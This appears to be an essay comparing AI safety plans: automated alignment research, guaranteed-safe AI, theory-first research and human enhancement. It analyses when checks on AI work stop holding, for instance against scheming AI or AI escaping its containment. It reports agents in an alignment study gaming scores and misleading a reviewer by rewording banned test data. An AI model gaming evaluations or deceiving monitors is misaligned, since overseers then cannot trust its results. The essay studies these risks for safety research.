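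Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison's setup favors the agents. The human researchers couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents tried roughly 150 methods per failure and the study reports the best. Anthropic's summary says that on deception, agents closed 85% of the gap and humans 20%, but the human figure is the average of six ideas. The agents' best method was only about 20% better than the best human one. The agents' clearest advantage is that they can make so many attempts, because running an agent costs about $4 an hour, while the human researchers were paid $150 an hour.

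Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 choose training data for an early version of the slightly more capable Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, while the version Anthropic released closed 72%. This is closer to what AI-assisted alignment would require, because a weaker model was improving a stronger one. But Sonnet 5 was trying to improve Petri scores, and the reported results are also Petri scores, so they are weaker evidence than results from a test that wasn't used in the search.

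A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a luckier score. In eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer, for example by varying the wording of training data that copied a banned test. None of these attempts became a reported result. Anthropic thinks it caught most of the cheating because the agents tended to reveal their intentions in their written reasoning, and warns that future models might not.

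An earlier version of the study had a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents need a benchmark to work against, so they can't address a failure that nobody has noticed or that is too rare to measure. They also say they didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks, and that they checked for damage only to mathematics, general knowledge and the ability to follow instructions.

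The August methods carried over to new tests, but those tests measured the same ten failures. The study is therefore good evidence that AI can automate the measurable part of alignment research, but it provides little evidence about the conceptual part that worries Carlsmith and Bowkis.

### The condition every plan has to meet

For any job that a plan gives to AI, let *N* be the lowest level of capability at which AI can do the job, and let *L* be the level at which the checks on its work stop being adequate. The plan needs

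*N* < *L*.

An AI less capable than *N* is no help, and one more capable than *L* can produce bad work that passes the checks, or escape its containment while producing good work. Developers can improve their position by finding a less capable AI that can still do the work, or by strengthening the checks, which raises *L*. *L* is lower if the AI might be scheming, because the checks then have to catch deliberate deception as well as accidents.

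*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* roughly defines which AI systems its approach is for. Ammann wants to use systems that are too dangerous for ordinary testing and may be unsafe for people to talk to directly. But the approach isn't meant for systems that could discover and exploit new physical principles just by computing, because engineers can't design a reliable container against physics they don't know about.

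Proofs meet the condition most easily. AI can already write very long formal proofs, and a perfect proof checker would be reliable no matter how capable the AI was. Real checkers are reliable only up to some level of AI capability, because capable models can find bugs in them, but each repair raises that level.

Specifications only partly meet this condition. AI can now draft good specifications for short programs, but people have to notice what a draft leaves out, and they overlooked errors in half of the official answers in CLEVER. A longer specification requires a more capable author and is harder to audit, so *N* rises and *L* falls. The condition probably holds when the program is short and the AI makes only honest mistakes. Nobody has shown that it holds when an AI that might be scheming drafts the full safety rules for a national grid.

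With world models, the limit depends heavily on what people can test. Engineers can compare a model with an ordinary day on the grid, but not with a disaster that has never happened. The most useful AI would identify ways for the grid to fail that the engineers hadn't considered, and the engineers would have trouble checking those parts of its work. There may be a comfortable margin between *N* and *L* for well-understood equipment, but there may be none for a new virus.

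Theory-first research has a wide safety margin when AI writes its proofs, but perhaps none when AI chooses its definitions. Choosing a good definition of alignment takes exceptional conceptual ability, and people have to check the choice using their own judgment. That judgment is unreliable on such questions, as the disagreements among researchers in TASTE suggest. Theorists who let AI choose their definitions therefore face the hardest problem of AI-assisted alignment. They can avoid much of it by choosing the definitions themselves and using AI only for the proofs.

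How much human enhancement depends on trusting AI varies by method. Embryo selection needs only ordinary statistics, and a sibling study can check the result. Narrow models that outline neurons are far too limited to deceive anyone. But nobody knows how capable an AI would have to be to fill the gaps in a brain emulation, and the emulation could pass its tests even if its values had changed.

### Whether the necessary AI would come too late

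Dickson argues, in effect, that world models fail this condition. Dickson accepts that AI is getting better at proofs, but says the harder work of modelling and specification comes first. Human experts have already spent something like millions of hours on the underlying science. Artificial general intelligence, as people usually define it, would be about as capable as a human expert, so even a huge amount of its labor might not produce the missing models soon. Producing them soon would take superintelligence, which would arrive too late to help.

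Ammann replies that AI's help will come gradually, as it did in programming. Modelling assistants and systems that search the scientific literature for hypotheses extend what AI can already do, so they don't require a sudden leap to superintelligence. As evidence of progress, Ammann notes that success on miniF2F, a set of formal mathematics problems, had risen from 26% to 63% in a year.

Since then, AI has gone from those problems to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Dickson had expected progress on proofs, so this doesn't settle the argument about modelling. The formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem is more relevant, because a team of agents finished it far sooner than Anthropic had expected. Large amounts of expert-level labor can evidently speed up some work greatly. But those agents could use Lean to check a step within moments, while someone modelling a virus may wait weeks for an experiment.

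Dickson's argument is therefore weakest where engineers already have the knowledge and lack only the time to write it down formally, which is true of much of a power grid. The argument is strongest where the knowledge doesn't exist yet, as with many of the ways a new virus could harm people.

A plan can also be too late simply because companies have already released AI systems without any verification. A modelling assistant won't prevent harm from those systems, even if it is useful and safe to check.

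### A prover that sees only mathematics

Dalrymple and colleagues suggested getting proofs from an AI with very limited abilities. Their prover would interact only with a proof assistant and could only add formal facts to a library. It would learn from texts on mathematics and computer science, and would communicate with people only to formalize statements, reason about them or develop related theories. They expected it to reach a near-expert level without learning much about the outside world, so it would have little opportunity to seek power there.

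People no longer get their proofs this way. Claude, which formalized Fermat's Last Theorem, is a general-purpose model, and ARIA now expects to rely on general frontier models too. Such systems contain a lot of information about people and computer security, and one of them helped find a flaw in Lean's kernel, so nobody can call them safe on the grounds that they are limited to mathematics. Safety now depends on the sandbox, the independent kernels and the people who decide what to do with the proof.

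Returning to the original idea would take a lot of work. Carlsmith discusses a similar hope, that AI systems could work on safety without ever encountering sensitive subjects such as human psychology, and points out that this would mean departing greatly from the usual training on internet text. Developers would also need to filter the training texts carefully, because the computer science literature covers hacking, proof-checker bugs and AI safety itself.

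A restricted prover might still be worth building if general models become so capable that people no longer trust any sandbox to hold them. But it would protect only the part of the plan that already has the best checks. Someone still has to write the world model, and a prover that knows nothing about the world can't help much with that.

### Whether human enhancement has enough time

The "too late" objection also applies to enhancement. The child in the embryo-selection example couldn't start alignment research until about 2050. Benson-Tilsen's *FAQ* on the subject concedes that if artificial general intelligence arrives within 15 years, changing the genes of future children will be "almost totally useless".

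Suppose the chance that it arrives in any given year, if it hasn't already, is *h*. The chance that it still hasn't arrived after *t* years is (1 − *h*)<sup>*t*</sup>. The chance that it won't have arrived by 2050 is about 31% if *h* is 5%, and about 9% if *h* is 10%.

Benson-Tilsen replies that even a small chance is worth a lot when the stakes are this high. He imagines an intervention that would save the world in 40 years' time instead of 50. It helps only if the dangerous AI would have arrived during those ten years, so the benefit is

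(1 − *h*)<sup>40</sup> − (1 − *h*)<sup>50</sup>.

This benefit shrinks quickly as *h* grows, from about 5 percentage points if *h* is 5% to about 1 point if it is 10% and about a hundredth of a point if it is 20%. The calculation is right, but the reply depends on enhancement saving the world by the 40-year mark.

The case therefore depends on how soon such AI is likely to arrive. Benson-Tilsen thinks that current systems gained most of their abilities by copying what people had already worked out, and that they are still much worse than humans at forming new concepts and learning from few examples. AI's mathematics in late 2026 is hard to explain as copying, since no human had a proof of the Riemann hypothesis to copy. He could answer that mathematics is unusual because AI can check its own progress there, and that forming good new concepts is different. That may be true, but relying on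 it is risky for a plan that needs more than 20 years.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait for children to grow up, but Benson-Tilsen doubts it would be faster without an effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project. Geneticists can learn from huge numbers of people who are already alive, whereas each experiment on an adult brain might take a year and yield one data point. Researchers would probably need many such experiments in sequence.

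#### What a halt would have to permit

A long halt to AI development would give enhancement the time it needs. Benson-Tilsen also thinks a halt needs something like enhancement, because a pause alone only postpones the danger. If enhancement is the only lasting solution, making it available a year sooner is worth as much as extending the pause by a year.

The terms of the halt would affect each method differently. Even a strict ban on new AI would hardly affect embryo selection. Gene editing would benefit from an exception for models trained only on DNA, proteins and cells. The main obstacle to Benson-Tilsen's preferred method is laboratory work with stem cells, so it could probably proceed without the exception, though more slowly.

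Brain emulation might deliver results faster than any other enhancement method, but it would need much more AI. Its developers would have to run image-tracing models on an enormous scale, and might have to train new neural networks to imitate parts of the brain that nobody understands. Those networks could become a new and powerful form of AI, so a government enforcing a halt would have good reason to forbid training them. This makes emulation the hardest enhancement method to allow safely. Carlsmith thinks emulation could rely less on a very long global pause than the other methods do, but still expects most versions to need significant restraint.

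Regulators would have to decide what counts as AI for biology. A limit on computing power would be fairly easy to enforce, but it could block brain tracing while allowing a small general agent. A ban on training with ordinary internet text would separate a DNA model from a chatbot much better, but inspectors would need to see the training data. Regulators would also have to decide whether biologists could keep using general agents that already exist. Allowing this would preserve much of the speed, but biologists would still have to worry about what the agents leave out.

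### Comparing the plans

One plan can include both a proof that a program checks in minutes and a world model that nobody can fully test, so the table lists the main jobs separately. The entries are judgments about what would happen if people carried out the listed checks.

| Plan and job | What AI writes | What checks it | How soon errors show | Can people undo them? | Would scheming matter? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
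| AI-assisted alignment: measurable failures | Training methods and data | Benchmarks, hidden tests and audits | Hours or days, if a test covers the failure | Yes, before release | Yes, if the AI can game the tests |
| AI-assisted alignment: conceptual research | Theories and safety assessments | Human judgment, with AI help | Possibly only after release | Possibly not | Yes, a great deal |
| Guaranteed-safe AI: proofs | Proofs and code | Proof checkers | Minutes, or longer if a checker has a bug | Yes, until someone relies on a false proof | Very little |
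| Guaranteed-safe AI: specifications | Draft rules | People, test cases and searches for counterexamples | Days to years | Yes, if the first failure is minor | Yes |
| Guaranteed-safe AI: world models | Programs that predict what will happen | Measurements, expert audits and runtime monitors | Seconds for common errors, decades for rare ones | Depends on the first failure | Yes |
| Theory-first research | Proofs, and perhaps definitions and questions | Proof checkers for proofs, people for the rest | Minutes for proofs, years for definitions | Yes, until developers rely on the theory | Little for proofs, a great deal for definitions |
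| Enhancement: embryo selection and editing | Predictions about genes, designs for editing tools | Sibling studies and laboratory tests | Days to months for some errors, decades for side effects | Not after a child is born | Hardly, unless general agents choose the edits or report the results |
| Enhancement: brain emulation | Wiring maps, and perhaps substitutes for unknown biology | Comparison with the original person | Years | Only while people can still switch it off | Yes, if the emulation's values have changed |
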